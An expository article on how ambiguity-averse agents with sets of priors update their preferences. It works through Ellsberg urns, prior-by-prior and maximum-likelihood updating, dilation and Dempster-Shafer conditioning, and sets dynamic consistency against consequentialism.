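# Updating rules for ambiguous beliefs and the off-history term in infra-Bayesian conditioning

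## Ambiguity-averse preferences and what an update rule is asked to do

In decision theory, an update rule turns an agent's preferences before it learns something into its preferences afterwards. When the agent's beliefs form a single probability distribution, the standard rule is Bayes' rule, which drops the possibilities that the new information excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Often, though, the available information does not single out one distribution. Economists and statisticians then commonly represent the agent's beliefs, which are called ambiguous, by a set of distributions. They suppose that the agent ranks its plans by how well each does under the distribution that is worst for that plan. An agent that ranks plans this way is called ambiguity-averse.

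Bayes' rule alone does not determine how an ambiguity-averse agent with a set of probability distributions should update. The agent can apply the rule to every distribution in the set or only to some of them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world, adds a constant called the off-history term, which represents what the agent expected to receive in the circumstances that the new information rules out. These update rules lead to different choices even in very small problems. Explaining why requires a precise account of the agent's preferences and of the properties people want an update rule to have.

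### Acts, priors and the worst case

An act is a function that gives a payoff for each state of the world. For example, a bet on rain pays 1 in states where it rains and 0 in the others. Payoffs are measured in utility, so they already account for ordinary risk aversion, such as preferring a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100. Any remaining caution is about the probabilities. An event is a set of states. A plan is an act that the agent builds by making a choice for each contingency, such as "take the bus if it rains, otherwise walk".

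Under expected utility, the agent has one distribution p and values an act f at its average payoff under p. This average, written p(f), is the sum over all states s of p(s) times f(s).

The best-known evidence against this as a description of how people choose comes from thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from one of them. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the subject does not know how many of each. A winning bet pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the two colours within an urn, and to prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability distribution fits that pattern, because black and red from urn B would each need a probability below 1/2, yet the two have to sum to 1.

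A set of distributions does fit. Suppose the agent entertains every probability of black in urn B from 0.4 to 0.6. Each bet on urn B then has a worst-case value of 0.4, against 0.5 for a bet on urn A. This is maxmin expected utility. The agent has a closed convex set C of distributions, its set of priors, and ranks acts by

V(f) = the minimum of p(f) over all p in C.

The formula follows from conditions that can be stated without mentioning probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a ranking of acts has this form exactly when it is complete, transitive and continuous, respects dominance (an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall), and satisfies two more distinctive axioms. The first, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the agent is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of them is at least as good as f. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide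 whether to bet on black or on red from urn B gives a winning chance of 1/2 whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore a hedge, and the agent above values it at 0.5 but each bet alone at 0.4. The second, certainty-independence, requires that if the agent prefers f to g, it still prefers f after mixing both acts, in the same proportion, with the same constant payoff. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third act. An agent that likes to hedge can violate that stronger requirement, because the third act may offset the uncertainty in g without doing the same for f.

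Unless the agent is indifferent among all acts, its choices determine C uniquely, but they do not reveal why C is as large as it is. A large set may come from little information or from a cautious temperament, and Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in this model. Readers might therefore interpret an update rule that discards priors as either learning or a loss of caution.

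Maxmin expected utility treats distributions in an all-or-nothing way: each one either lies in C and counts in full, or lies outside and does not count. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, put a penalty in place of the set. A variational preference ranks acts by

V(f) = the minimum, over all distributions p, of p(f) + c(p).

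The penalty c(p) must be nonnegative, convex and lower semicontinuous. It may be infinite, but it must equal 0 for at least one p. A large penalty makes p less likely to be the minimiser, so p has less influence on choice. If the penalty is 0 inside C and infinite outside it, the formula becomes maxmin expected utility. If C also has only one member, the formula becomes expected utility.

With this extra freedom, the value of a bet need not be proportional to its stake. Suppose a coin has unknown bias, p is the probability of heads, and the penalty is (p − 1/2)². The value of a bet that pays x on heads, with x between 0 and 1, is the minimum over p of px + (p − 1/2)². The minimum is at p = 1/2 − x/2, where the value is x/2 − x²/4. A bet with a stake of 1 is therefore worth 0.25, a quarter of the stake, while a bet with a stake of 0.1 is worth 0.0475, nearly half the stake. A maxmin agent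 would value both bets at the same fraction of the stake. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) traces the difference to a weaker form of certainty-independence, under which the ranking of two mixtures must stay the same when one constant is swapped for another but may change when the proportions of the mixture change. The paper also shows that when utility is bounded, several penalties can represent the same preference. For a maxmin preference, the zero-or-infinity penalty is the largest of these.

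### Conditional preferences and the sure-thing principle

Nothing so far involves learning. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility its classic axioms, derived preferences "given E" from preferences over whole acts. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) describes his method compactly. The act "f on E, h off E" pays as f does if event E happens and as h does otherwise. To test whether the agent prefers f to g given E, we choose some act h and compare "f on E, h off E" with "g on E, h off E". These two acts differ only if E happens, so a preference between them should reflect only what the agent wants in that case.

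This is well defined only if the answer is the same for every h. Savage's postulate P2 guarantees this by requiring that if "f on E, h off E" is at least as good as "g on E, h off E" for one h, it is at least as good for every h.

Most decision theorists now call P2 the sure-thing principle, but *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) recalls that Savage used the name for something looser. In Savage's example, a businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and also if he knew the Republican was going to win, so he should buy without knowing which. Savage kept the principle informal because it involves undefined notions of knowledge and possibility. Baccelli and Hartmann show that, for complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a rule for reasoning case by case. Under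 this rule, if the states are divided into a few events, and f does at least as well as g on each event taken singly, with a common h everywhere else, then f is at least as good as g overall.

Expected utility satisfies P2. The value of "f on E, h off E" is the probability-weighted sum of f's payoffs over the states in E, plus the same kind of sum for h's payoffs over the remaining states. Replacing f with g changes only the first sum, so the second cancels when the two acts are compared. Dividing the first sum by p(E), the probability of E, preserves the ranking and turns each weight p(s) into p(s)/p(E), the probability that Bayes' rule gives s after E is observed.

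Under maxmin expected utility the cancellation fails, because the minimum applies to the act as a whole. Payoffs off E help determine which prior is worst, and that prior also sets the weights on E. Savage's procedure still ranks f and g for any given h, but changing h can change the worst prior and therefore the ranking.

### An urn with 120 balls

Hanany and Klibanoff work with an example small enough to compute by hand, a variant of another of Ellsberg's urns. It contains 120 balls. The agent knows that 40 are black and that the other 80 are red or yellow in some unknown proportion. One ball comes out at random. Writing probabilities in the order black, red, yellow, the agent's set of priors consists of all distributions

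(1/3, a, 2/3 − a), with a between 1/4 and 5/12.

The facts about the urn alone would allow any a from 0 to 2/3. The narrower range, which is symmetric between red and yellow, describes an agent that thinks it can ignore extreme compositions.

After the draw, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is not, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. If it is yellow, the agent receives a fixed payoff that its choice of colour cannot affect. This payoff is 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in the other.

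A plan for either version is an act with three payoffs. "Bet on black if the ball is not yellow" is the act (1, 0, 0) when yellow pays 0 and (1, 0, 1) when yellow pays 1. The set of priors determines each act's value before the draw.

| Plan | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Bet on red | 1/4 | 2/3 |

When yellow pays 0, black wins with probability 1/3 under every prior, while red wins with probability a, which can be as low as 1/4. When yellow pays 1, the red plan wins on red or yellow, which together have probability 2/3 under every prior. The black plan wins on black or yellow, with probability 1 − a, which can be as low as 7/12. The agent wants to bet on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when yellow pays 1, each time picking the plan whose chance of winning it knows.

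The two columns show the dependence on h, since they compare the same bets on the event "not yellow" and differ only in what they pay if yellow is drawn. If yellow pays y, between 0 and 1, the black plan has value 1/3 + y/4 and the red plan has value 1/4 + 5y/12. The two are equal at y = 1/2, where both come to 11/24. The agent plans to bet on black when y is below 1/2 and on red when y is above it.

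An expected-utility agent could not have these preferences, because it would have to consider black more probable than red to choose black in one version, and less probable to choose red in the other.

### Three requirements

An update rule takes an agent's original preferences, an event E, and possibly other facts about the decision problem, and returns the preferences that guide the agent's choices once E has happened. Researchers judge these rules mainly by three properties.

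Dynamic consistency requires that a plan that was best beforehand is still best once the event it planned for has happened. In Hanany and Klibanoff's version, if the agent chose act g from a set of feasible acts, then after event E, g must be at least as good as every feasible act that agrees with g off E. The comparison is limited to these acts because someone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events will, on learning that E has happened, wish the whole budget had gone on E. That regret is not inconsistent, since betting everything on E would have meant giving up payoffs elsewhere. Stronger versions also require the agent's ranking of other feasible plans to survive, but the weak version is enough to cause problems.

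The case for dynamic consistency is partly practical. An agent without it can end up with an outcome that is worse in every state than another it could have had. It may also want to avoid free information, because it foresees that the information will change its behaviour in a way it now dislikes.

In this literature, consequentialism (not the moral theory of the same name) requires that preferences after E ignore what the agent would have received had E not happened. Once E has happened, two acts that agree on E must be equally good, even if their payoffs differ elsewhere. Pires builds this into the axioms for conditional preferences by giving the states outside E no weight. Hanany and Klibanoff's definition also requires that the updated preference depend only on the original preference and the event, so payoffs outside E cannot affect it indirectly through the agent's plan or the options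 it had. The idea is appealing because once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, what yellow would have paid seems irrelevant.

Closure requires the updated preference to belong to the same class as the original, so a maxmin agent should still be a maxmin agent after the news, with some new set of priors. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) defend closure because it lets a modeller use the same tools throughout a problem, and because it would be odd for axioms that are attractive before the news to lose their attraction afterwards. Dynamic consistency does not guarantee closure. Machina and Schmeidler proposed ranking acts after an event E by replacing their payoffs outside E with those of the original plan, then applying the old preference to the result. This keeps plans intact, but Hanany and Klibanoff note that it can turn a variational preference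 into a non-variational one.

An expected-utility agent faces no trade-off, because Bayes' rule has all three properties. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that it is also the only dynamically consistent rule if preferences have the expected-utility form both before and after the update and the updated preference does not depend on which acts were feasible. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, had already derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms for conditional choice.

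### Why the urn makes them collide

Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Beforehand, it strictly preferred to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 1. Dynamic consistency requires it to keep both plans. But with yellow ruled out, each bet pays 1 on its own color and 0 on the other in both versions of the choice. The versions differ only in what yellow would have paid, which consequentialism excludes from consideration. A consequentialist rule must therefore rank the two bets the same way in both versions. If it ranks black higher, the agent abandons its plan to bet on red where yellow pays 1. If it ranks red higher, the agent abandons its plan to bet on black where yellow pays 0.

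Hanany and Klibanoff put the same point in terms of decision trees. Backward induction, the usual method for solving a sequence of choices, snips the tree at the current node and treats what remains as the whole problem. In this problem the snipped trees are identical, so no theory that implies backward induction can reproduce the Ellsberg choices.

If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to black and 1/2 to red on hearing "not yellow", it is indifferent between the two bets, so strictly speaking each plan is still optimal. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this case by adding a third option, a hedge that pays 19/36 on black, 19/36 on red, and the usual fixed amount on yellow. Before the draw, the original plans are still the best ones. The hedge is worth about 0.308 where yellow pays 0, below the 1/3 of the black plan, and about 0.646 where yellow pays 1, below the 2/3 of the red plan.

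After the announcement, however, the hedge is a sure 19/36, slightly more than 1/2. To keep choosing black where yellow pays 0 and red where yellow pays 1, the agent must now find a bet on black and a bet on red each at least as good as a sure 19/36. Under consequentialism, the same conditional preference must satisfy both requirements. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets pays 1/2 whichever colour comes up. By uncertainty aversion, the mixture is at least as good as the worse of the two bets, and so at least as good as a sure 19/36. But 1/2 is less than 19/36, so the requirements contradict each other.

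The last step uses only uncertainty aversion after the update. Variational preferences are also uncertainty-averse, so replacing maxmin preferences with them does not help. This step is also the only one where the proof needs something like closure. An agent that became ambiguity-seeking after the update could value both bets above 19/36, though it would be strange for a cautious agent to change in this way after learning the colour of a ball.

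A further assumption, known as reduction, is that the agent cares only about which payoff goes with which state, not about how the tree arranges its choices and information. Some theories drop reduction in order to keep consequentialism. Hanany and Klibanoff reply that this still does not allow the Ellsberg choices in the urn, because consequentialism excludes them with or without reduction.

Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) treats violations of dynamic consistency as the general consequence of violating the sure-thing principle. His earlier comment, *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009), attributes the odd-looking dynamic behaviour of ambiguity-averse agents to basic trade-offs. Peter Hammond and Mark Machina reached opposite conclusions about whether a rational agent may take unrealised payoffs into account, and each rival update rule gives up something different.

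A rule that keeps consequentialism leads the agent to reverse its plans, and the resulting loss can be calculated for the urn. In the version where yellow pays 1, an agent that plans to bet on red but foresees switching to black on hearing "not yellow" in effect faces the act (1, 0, 1), worth 7/12 instead of 2/3. If the rule favours red instead, the loss occurs in the other version, where the value drops from 1/3 to 1/4. The loss is 1/12 in both cases, and the agent would give up as much as that to place its bet without hearing the announcement.

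## Updating every prior by Bayes' rule

Prior-by-prior updating is the most direct extension of Bayes' rule to a set of priors. When the agent learns that E has happened, it applies Bayes' rule to every prior in its set C, then ranks acts by their worst case over the resulting posteriors. The rule satisfies consequentialism, because every posterior gives probability 0 to the states outside E. It also satisfies closure, because the posteriors form a closed convex set as long as every prior gave E positive probability. However, it does not satisfy dynamic consistency.

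Pires defends the rule by arguing that an agent that ranks acts by their worst case is cautious, and a cautious agent does not reject a distribution until it is sure that the distribution cannot be the true one. If a prior gave E a probability of 1 in 1,000, E was unlikely but still possible, so observing E does not refute the prior. An agent that dropped the prior anyway would be taking a risk that it refused to take before it observed E.

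Pires concedes that the rule can look extreme, because the agent keeps using priors under which the observed event was very unlikely. Suppose the agent's set contains every distribution under which coin tosses are independent and have the same probability of heads, from 0.1 to 0.9, along with all mixtures of these distributions. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. Under the distribution with probability 0.1, past tosses carry no information about future ones, so Bayes' rule leaves its forecast at 0.1. The agent's worst case for heads on the next toss is therefore still 0.1, although such a coin had one chance in ten billion of producing the run. The problem lies partly in the set, since an agent would learn from the tosses if each of its priors spread its weight over many biases. Prior-by-prior updating does not fix a set that includes priors without this property.

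### Pires's axiom

Under maxmin expected utility, the result of Savage's test for preferences given E depends on the act h that fills in the payoffs off E. Pires's axiom uses only one choice of h for each act:

If an act f is exactly as good as a constant payoff y after updating on E, then the act that matches f on E and pays y off E is exactly as good as y before updating.

The axiom may look obvious, since the agent gets something worth y if E happens and y if it does not. Pires justifies it differently, arguing that the agent should be pessimistic about the states in E in the same way before and after learning that E happened. The worst prior for the combined act should divide its weight among those states in the same proportions as the worst posterior for f.

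Pires also assumes that the agent is a maxmin agent both before and after E, with the same utilities. Given this, and if every prior gives E positive probability, the axiom holds exactly when the agent updates prior by prior. The proof depends on one line of algebra. Write p(f | E) for the expected payoff of f under p after Bayes' rule. Under a prior p, "f on E, y off E" has expected payoff

p(E) × p(f | E) + (1 − p(E)) × y = y + p(E) × (p(f | E) − y).

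Under a prior p, the expected value of the combined act is therefore above y if p(f | E) is above y, and below y if p(f | E) is below y. The probability of E affects only the size of the difference between that value and y.

If the agent updates prior by prior, the value y of f given E is the lowest p(f | E) over all the priors. The combined act's expected value is at least y under every prior and exactly y under the prior that attains the minimum. It is therefore worth y beforehand, as the axiom requires.

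Suppose that the agent obeys the axiom, and let D be its set of distributions after E. If some posterior were missing from D, some act f would have a lower expected payoff under that posterior than under anything in D, because D is closed and convex. Let y be the value of f given E, which is its minimum expected payoff over D. The combined act would be worth less than y under the prior behind the missing posterior, so it would be worth less than y to the agent too, contrary to the axiom. If instead D contained a distribution that was not a posterior of any prior, some act f would have a lower expected payoff under that distribution than under every posterior. Its value y given E would then be lower than p(f | E) for every prior p, so the combined act would be worth more than y under every prior, again contrary to the axiom. So D is exactly the set of posteriors.

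The argument against extra distributions fails if some prior gives E probability 0. Under such a prior, the combined act is worth y whatever f is, so the agent can't value the act above y. The axiom still requires D to contain every posterior that Bayes' rule can produce, but the agent may add others, so its original preferences no longer determine its updated ones.

The same algebra makes the lowest p(f | E) easier to compute. Instead of minimising a ratio, one can guess a value y and find the lowest expected value, over the original priors, of an act that yields f − y on E and 0 elsewhere. The guess is too low if this minimum is positive, too high if it is negative, and right if it is 0. Pires notes that statisticians already used this technique, and that Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities includes it as a "generalized Bayes rule". The agent still needs to keep the whole set.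 Pires cites Jean-Yves Jaffray's result that the lowest posterior probability of each event does not, in general, determine the set of posteriors.

Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, gives separate axioms for the generalized Bayes rule in a setting where payoffs arrive over many periods. Wang also requires the original set of priors to contain every distribution formed by combining one prior's probabilities for the possible news with any choice of posteriors for what follows. Pires allows any closed convex set, including sets that lead the agent to reverse its plans.

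### The urn after "not yellow"

The urn with 120 balls has such a set, with black at 1/3 and red at a, between 1/4 and 5/12. After the announcement that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black is

(1/3) / (1/3 + a),

which falls from 4/7 at a = 1/4 to 4/9 at a = 5/12. The probability of red runs from 3/7 to 5/9. A bet on black is therefore worth 4/9 and a bet on red 3/7, whatever yellow would have paid. The agent bets on black in both versions of the problem. Where yellow pays 0, that was its plan. Where yellow pays 1, it had planned to bet on red, and it reverses the plan.

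Pires's axiom does not prevent the reversal because it links the new preferences to the old ones through only a few acts. The relevant act for the bet on black pays 4/9 on yellow, and the one for the bet on red pays 3/7. Before the draw, the agent favoured black whenever yellow paid less than 1/2, as it does in both acts. The axiom does not constrain the agent's choice between the bets when yellow pays 1.

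Adding Hanany and Klibanoff's hedge makes the problem worse. After the announcement, the hedge is worth 19/36 for certain, well above 4/9, so the agent takes it in both versions and abandons both of its original plans.

The justification in Faro and Lefort (2019), *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, makes these reversals easier to accept. It gives the agent two rankings. The first ranks f above g only if f has higher expected utility under every prior, and it leaves the pair unranked if the order depends on the prior. The second, the maxmin ranking, compares every pair.

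The unanimous ranking satisfies the sure-thing principle. Replacing g with f on E changes the expected payoff under p by p(E) × (p(f | E) − p(g | E)), whatever the payoffs outside E. The agent can therefore keep all its unanimous judgements after E by ranking f above g exactly when f has the higher expected payoff under every posterior. If it makes its remaining choices by the worst case over those same posteriors, it is updating prior by prior. In the urn, red is likelier than black under some priors and less likely under others, so the plan to bet on red was never a unanimous judgement. The agent chose that plan out of caution, and can reverse it while keeping all its unanimous judgements. This defence will not persuade someone who thinks that a plan chosen out of caution should be kept as firmly as any other, and the agent still loses 1/12 by the reversal.

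### Updating a penalty

Li (2022), in *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, shows that the converse of Pires's axiom also determines how a variational agent updates its penalty c. Under this converse, if "f on E, y off E" is worth y beforehand, then f is worth y given E. Li also assumes that raising the payoff in any single state makes an act better, which ensures that every distribution with penalty 0 gives E positive probability.

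To derive the formula, let y be the constant for which the combined act is worth y. By the definition of variational preferences, y is the minimum over all q of

q(E) × q(f | E) + (1 − q(E)) × y + c(q).

So q(E) × y is at most q(E) × q(f | E) + c(q) for every q, with equality for the q that attains the minimum. Dividing by q(E) shows that y is the minimum of q(f | E) + c(q)/q(E) over the distributions that give E positive probability. Many of these have the same conditional distribution p given E, and among them only the one with the lowest c(q)/q(E) can matter. The updated penalty is therefore

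c_E(p) = the minimum of c(q)/q(E), over all q whose conditional on E is p.

The division puts payoffs and penalties back on the same scale. Before we learn that E happened, the payoffs on E are weighted by the probability of E, while the penalty counts in full. Afterwards, those payoffs count in full too, so the penalty has to grow by the same factor.

For example, suppose the coin whose probability of heads, p, carries the penalty (p − 1/2)² is tossed only if a fair die shows an even number. After an even number, the penalty doubles to 2(p − 1/2)². A bet that pays 1 on heads is then worth 0.375, with the minimum at p = 1/4. As the axiom requires, an act that pays 1 on heads, 0 on tails and 0.375 on an odd number is worth 0.375 before the roll.

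For a maxmin agent, every prior in the set has penalty 0, and 0 divided by any positive probability is still 0, so the formula reduces to prior-by-prior updating. Li suggests that the complaint that this rule treats good and bad predictors alike is really about the maxmin form rather than the updating rule. Suppose that in the coin-tossing example a fair coin has penalty 0, a coin with probability 0.1 of heads has penalty 0.01, mixtures of the two have penalties in proportion, and all other distributions are excluded. After ten heads, the penalty on the second coin is 0.01 divided by one ten-billionth, or 100 million, and the agent can disregard that coin in any ordinary bet. Li's point holds for distributions with a positive penalty, but a distribution that starts at 0 stays at 0 however badly it predicted, so a variational agent with many such distributions has the same problem as a maxmin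 agent.

The unanimity argument leads to the same formula. Suppose the agent counts f as at least as good as g when, for every p, p(g) exceeds p(f) by no more than the penalty c(p). When the agent compares "f on E, g off E" with g, this condition becomes p(E) × (p(g | E) − p(f | E)) ≤ c(p) for every p. Dividing by p(E) again turns the penalty into c(p)/p(E).

In *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005) fix in advance what the agent will learn and when, then ask which penalties make a variational agent dynamically consistent. In a problem with one piece of news, the penalty on a distribution q must be the sum of two parts. The first is the average of the updated penalties, weighted by the probabilities that q gives to the possible news and multiplied by a discount factor. The second is the lowest penalty on any distribution that gives the news those same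 probabilities.

Li's formula is consistent with this condition. If q has conditional p on E and incurs no other penalty, either for its probabilities of the news or for its conditionals on other events, then, discounting aside, c(q) equals q(E) × c_E(p). Dividing by q(E) gives the updated penalty, c_E(p), and no other q with the same conditional on E has a lower ratio c(q)/q(E). Where the condition of Maccheroni and colleagues fails, Li's formula still produces an updated preference, but the agent may reverse its plans.

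The condition holds for multiplier preferences, which macroeconomists use to model agents that distrust their own forecasts. The penalty on q is a constant times its relative entropy, a standard measure of how far q is from a reference distribution r. Li shows that updating such a preference amounts to applying Bayes' rule to r. Relative entropy splits into a part for the probability of E, a part for the states outside E, and q(E) times a part for the states inside E. The best q sets the first two parts to 0, and dividing by q(E) leaves only the part for the states inside E.

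Li claims the same result for mean-variance preferences, whose penalty uses squared deviations from r, but the calculation fails for them. Let r give four states equal probability, let the penalty be the sum of q(s)²/r(s) minus 1, and let E consist of the first two states. Consider the conditional distribution on E that gives the first state probability 1. If q has this conditional distribution, gives E probability t, and divides the rest equally between the last two states, its penalty is 6t² − 4t + 1. Dividing by t gives 1 at t = 1/2, which is the value obtained by applying Bayes' rule to r, but only 0.9 at t = 0.4. The minimum is therefore below the value Li's proof assigns to it. This fits what Maccheroni and colleagues found, that mean-variance agents are not dynamically consistent.

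### Dilation

Prior-by-prior updating can also make an agent less certain whatever it learns. Suppose the agent will hear exactly one of several messages. Dilation occurs when, after every possible message, the range of probabilities for some event A contains the old range and is wider. In the 120-ball urn, the probability of black goes from exactly 1/3 to a range wholly above 1/3 after "not yellow", and to 0 after "yellow". Neither result contains 1/3, so the urn is not an example of dilation.

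Ellsberg's urn B, for which the agent's probability of black ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, provides an example. Someone tosses a fair coin and separately draws a ball from the urn, showing the agent neither. The agent is then told whether the two "match", meaning heads with black or tails with red. If black has probability t, a match has probability t/2 + (1 − t)/2 = 1/2. The probability of heads is t after "match" and 1 − t after "no match". The agent's probability of heads therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, whichever message it hears.

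A bet that pays 1 on heads falls in value from 0.5 to 0.4 after either message, so the agent would refuse to exchange it for a sure 0.45 before the announcement but accept afterwards. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that, for a Bayesian with a single prior, free information is worth having before a final decision.

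With a single prior, the probability of heads before the message is an average of its probabilities after the two possible messages, so it cannot be higher than both. With a set of priors, the lowest probability of heads can be higher beforehand than after either message, because the worst prior can change with the message. Here it has t = 0.4 after "match" and t = 0.6 after "no match". Pires's axiom allows this because it applies to one event at a time and fixes a constant payoff outside that event.

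Dilation also requires the agent to be unsure whether the message makes A more or less likely. If the range for A widens in both directions after a message, some prior must make A less likely given the message than before, and another must make it more likely. Because the set is convex, it also contains a prior between these two under which A and the message are independent. In the example, this is the prior with t = 1/2. If the agent knew that a match favoured heads, its set would contain no such prior, and its range could not widen in both directions.

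The difficulty with the rule is that the agent values a bet on heads at 0.5 beforehand, even though it can foresee valuing the bet at 0.4 whether it hears "match" or "no match". After "match", a bet on heads is a bet on black from urn B, which an ambiguity-averse agent already valued at 0.4. After "no match", it is a bet on red from the same urn, also worth 0.4. A defender of the rule can say that both of these later valuations are reasonable, and anyone who accepts the original Ellsberg preferences has little ground for objecting to either.

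The announcement is also a signal of unknown reliability, since the probability of hearing "match" when the coin shows heads is t. Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating under Imprecise Information*, extend Bayesian updating for maxmin agents to signals of this kind. Their axiom, like Pires's, compares uncertain acts with certain ones. If every possible source of the information favours an uncertain act over a certain payoff, the agent must prefer the uncertain act.

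*Divisive conditioning* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1997) shows that in some statistical models with sets of priors, dilation persists even as the sample grows without limit. It also derives the rate at which dilation occurs.

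## Updating only the priors that made the event likeliest

After ten heads in a row, an agent that updates every prior may still base its worst case on a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads. Maximum-likelihood updating removes that coin by keeping only the priors that gave the observed event its highest probability and applying Bayes' rule to those. Only the coin with a 0.9 chance of heads remains, so the agent's forecast for heads on the next toss narrows from the range 0.1–0.9 to 0.9.

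Maximum likelihood is a standard way to choose among hypotheses in classical statistics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, reached the same rule by adapting Savage's method of defining preferences given an event.

### Fixing the payoffs off the event

Savage's test can give a maxmin agent different answers for different acts h off E. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore fix one h in advance and use it for every comparison. Each choice of h gives a different update rule. All of these rules satisfy consequentialism, because h does not vary with the agent's plan or its options. (The infra-Bayesian update instead lets h be the agent's own plan.)

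In the 120-ball urn, h is a payoff for yellow. If the agent fixes that payoff at 1, it keeps the ranking of the two bets that it had beforehand in the version where yellow pays 1, so it bets on red in both versions. If it fixes the payoff at 0, it bets on black in both. Fixing h guarantees that the agent keeps its earlier ranking only among plans that pay h off the event.

Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that the best available prize is a fitting choice of h for an ambiguity-averse agent. Pires explains the resulting pessimistic rule as disappointment, since the agent evaluates its options as if it would have received the best possible outcome had E not happened. Setting h to the worst prize instead gives an optimistic rule, under which the agent is relieved that E happened.

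The link with maximum likelihood takes one line of algebra. If the agent receives a payoff z whenever E does not happen, the combined act has expected payoff

p(E) × p(f | E) + (1 − p(E)) × z = z − p(E) × (z − p(f | E))

under a prior p. The worst prior is the one that makes p(E) × (z − p(f | E)) largest. A prior can do badly here by making E likely, since E costs the agent the prize z, or by making f pay poorly once E has happened. As z grows, the first consideration swamps the second. In the limit, the agent looks only at the priors that gave E its highest probability, and uses p(f | E) to choose the worst among them.

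The best available prize may not be large enough to make the pessimistic rule agree with maximum-likelihood updating. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's set consists of two priors and their mixtures. Under the first prior, E is certain and a bet wins with probability 0.5. Under the second, E has probability 0.9 and the bet wins with probability 0.1 given E. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first prior and values the bet at 0.5. The pessimistic rule fixes the best prize, 1, off E, so the combined act is worth 0.5 under the first prior but 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 under the second. A sure payoff x on E, with the same prize off E, is worth x beforehand in the worst case, so the pessimistic rule values the bet at 0.19.

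The two rules agree on this bet only if the payoff off E is at least 4.1, more than four times the best prize on offer. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, found the same kind of gap in another three-state example and used it to work out what maximum-likelihood updating requires of a maxmin agent in general. Cheng assumes that payoffs have no upper limit and that the set of priors has finitely many corners. Under these assumptions, the agent updates by maximum likelihood exactly when, for every act f worth x given E, "f on E, z off E" is as good as "x on E, z off E" for all sufficiently large z. How large z must be depends on f, so no single h works for every act.

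The example also shows that the pessimistic rule can violate closure. If the prize for winning the bet falls from 1 to 0.2, the first prior becomes the worst one, and the bet is worth 0.1, or half the prize. When the prize was 1, the bet was worth less than a fifth of the prize. A maxmin agent would value both bets at the same fraction of the prize, so the updated preference does not have the maxmin form. Maximum-likelihood updating avoids this problem because it always returns a closed convex set of posteriors.

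### Dempster-Shafer conditioning

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the pessimistic rule and maximum-likelihood updating coincide for agents that fit both maxmin expected utility and Choquet expected utility, two theories of ambiguity. Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with a capacity, a function v that gives each event a number between 0 and 1 and never gives a larger event a smaller number. The capacities of an event and its complement may sum to less than 1, which allows for ambiguity. The theory values a bet that pays 1 on A at v(A). For an act with several payoffs, it weights each step up in payoff by the capacity of receiving at least that much.

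A maxmin agent fits this second theory when its set of priors comes from a convex capacity. That means that

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B, and that the set contains every distribution that gives each event at least its capacity. The capacity of an event is then its lowest probability over the set. The urn with 120 balls meets this condition.

For a capacity, the pessimistic rule leads straight to a formula that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had proposed on other grounds. A bet on A given E, with the best prize of 1 off E, is simply a bet on "A or not E", so it is worth v(A or not E). A sure x on E, with 1 off E, is worth v(not E) + x × (1 − v(not E)). Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the updated capacity of A:

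v(A | E) = (v(A or not E) − v(not E)) / (1 − v(not E)).

This is the Dempster-Shafer rule. It agrees with maximum-likelihood updating on a bet if a single prior gives both "not E" and "A or not E" their lowest probabilities. Convexity guarantees such a prior for any nested events, and "not E" is contained in "A or not E". In the example with values 0.19 and 0.5, no such prior exists, because the first prior gives "not E" its lowest probability and the second gives "A or not E" its lowest.

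*Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) gives a more easily pictured proof of the equivalence for belief functions, the special capacities for which Dempster and Shafer designed their rule. The agent can imagine that chance first selects a set of states according to known probabilities, and that some unknown process then picks one state from it. On learning E, the agent discards the sets that contain no state in E. If a set contains states both inside and outside E, the agent keeps all of its probability and assigns it to the states inside.

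In the 120-ball urn, the agent's priors correspond to 40 black balls, 30 red, 30 yellow, and 20 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. When the agent learns "not yellow", it removes the 30 yellow balls and treats all 20 undetermined ones as red, which leaves 40 black and 50 red. Updating only the prior that makes "not yellow" most likely gives the same result, because under that prior none of the undetermined balls is yellow.

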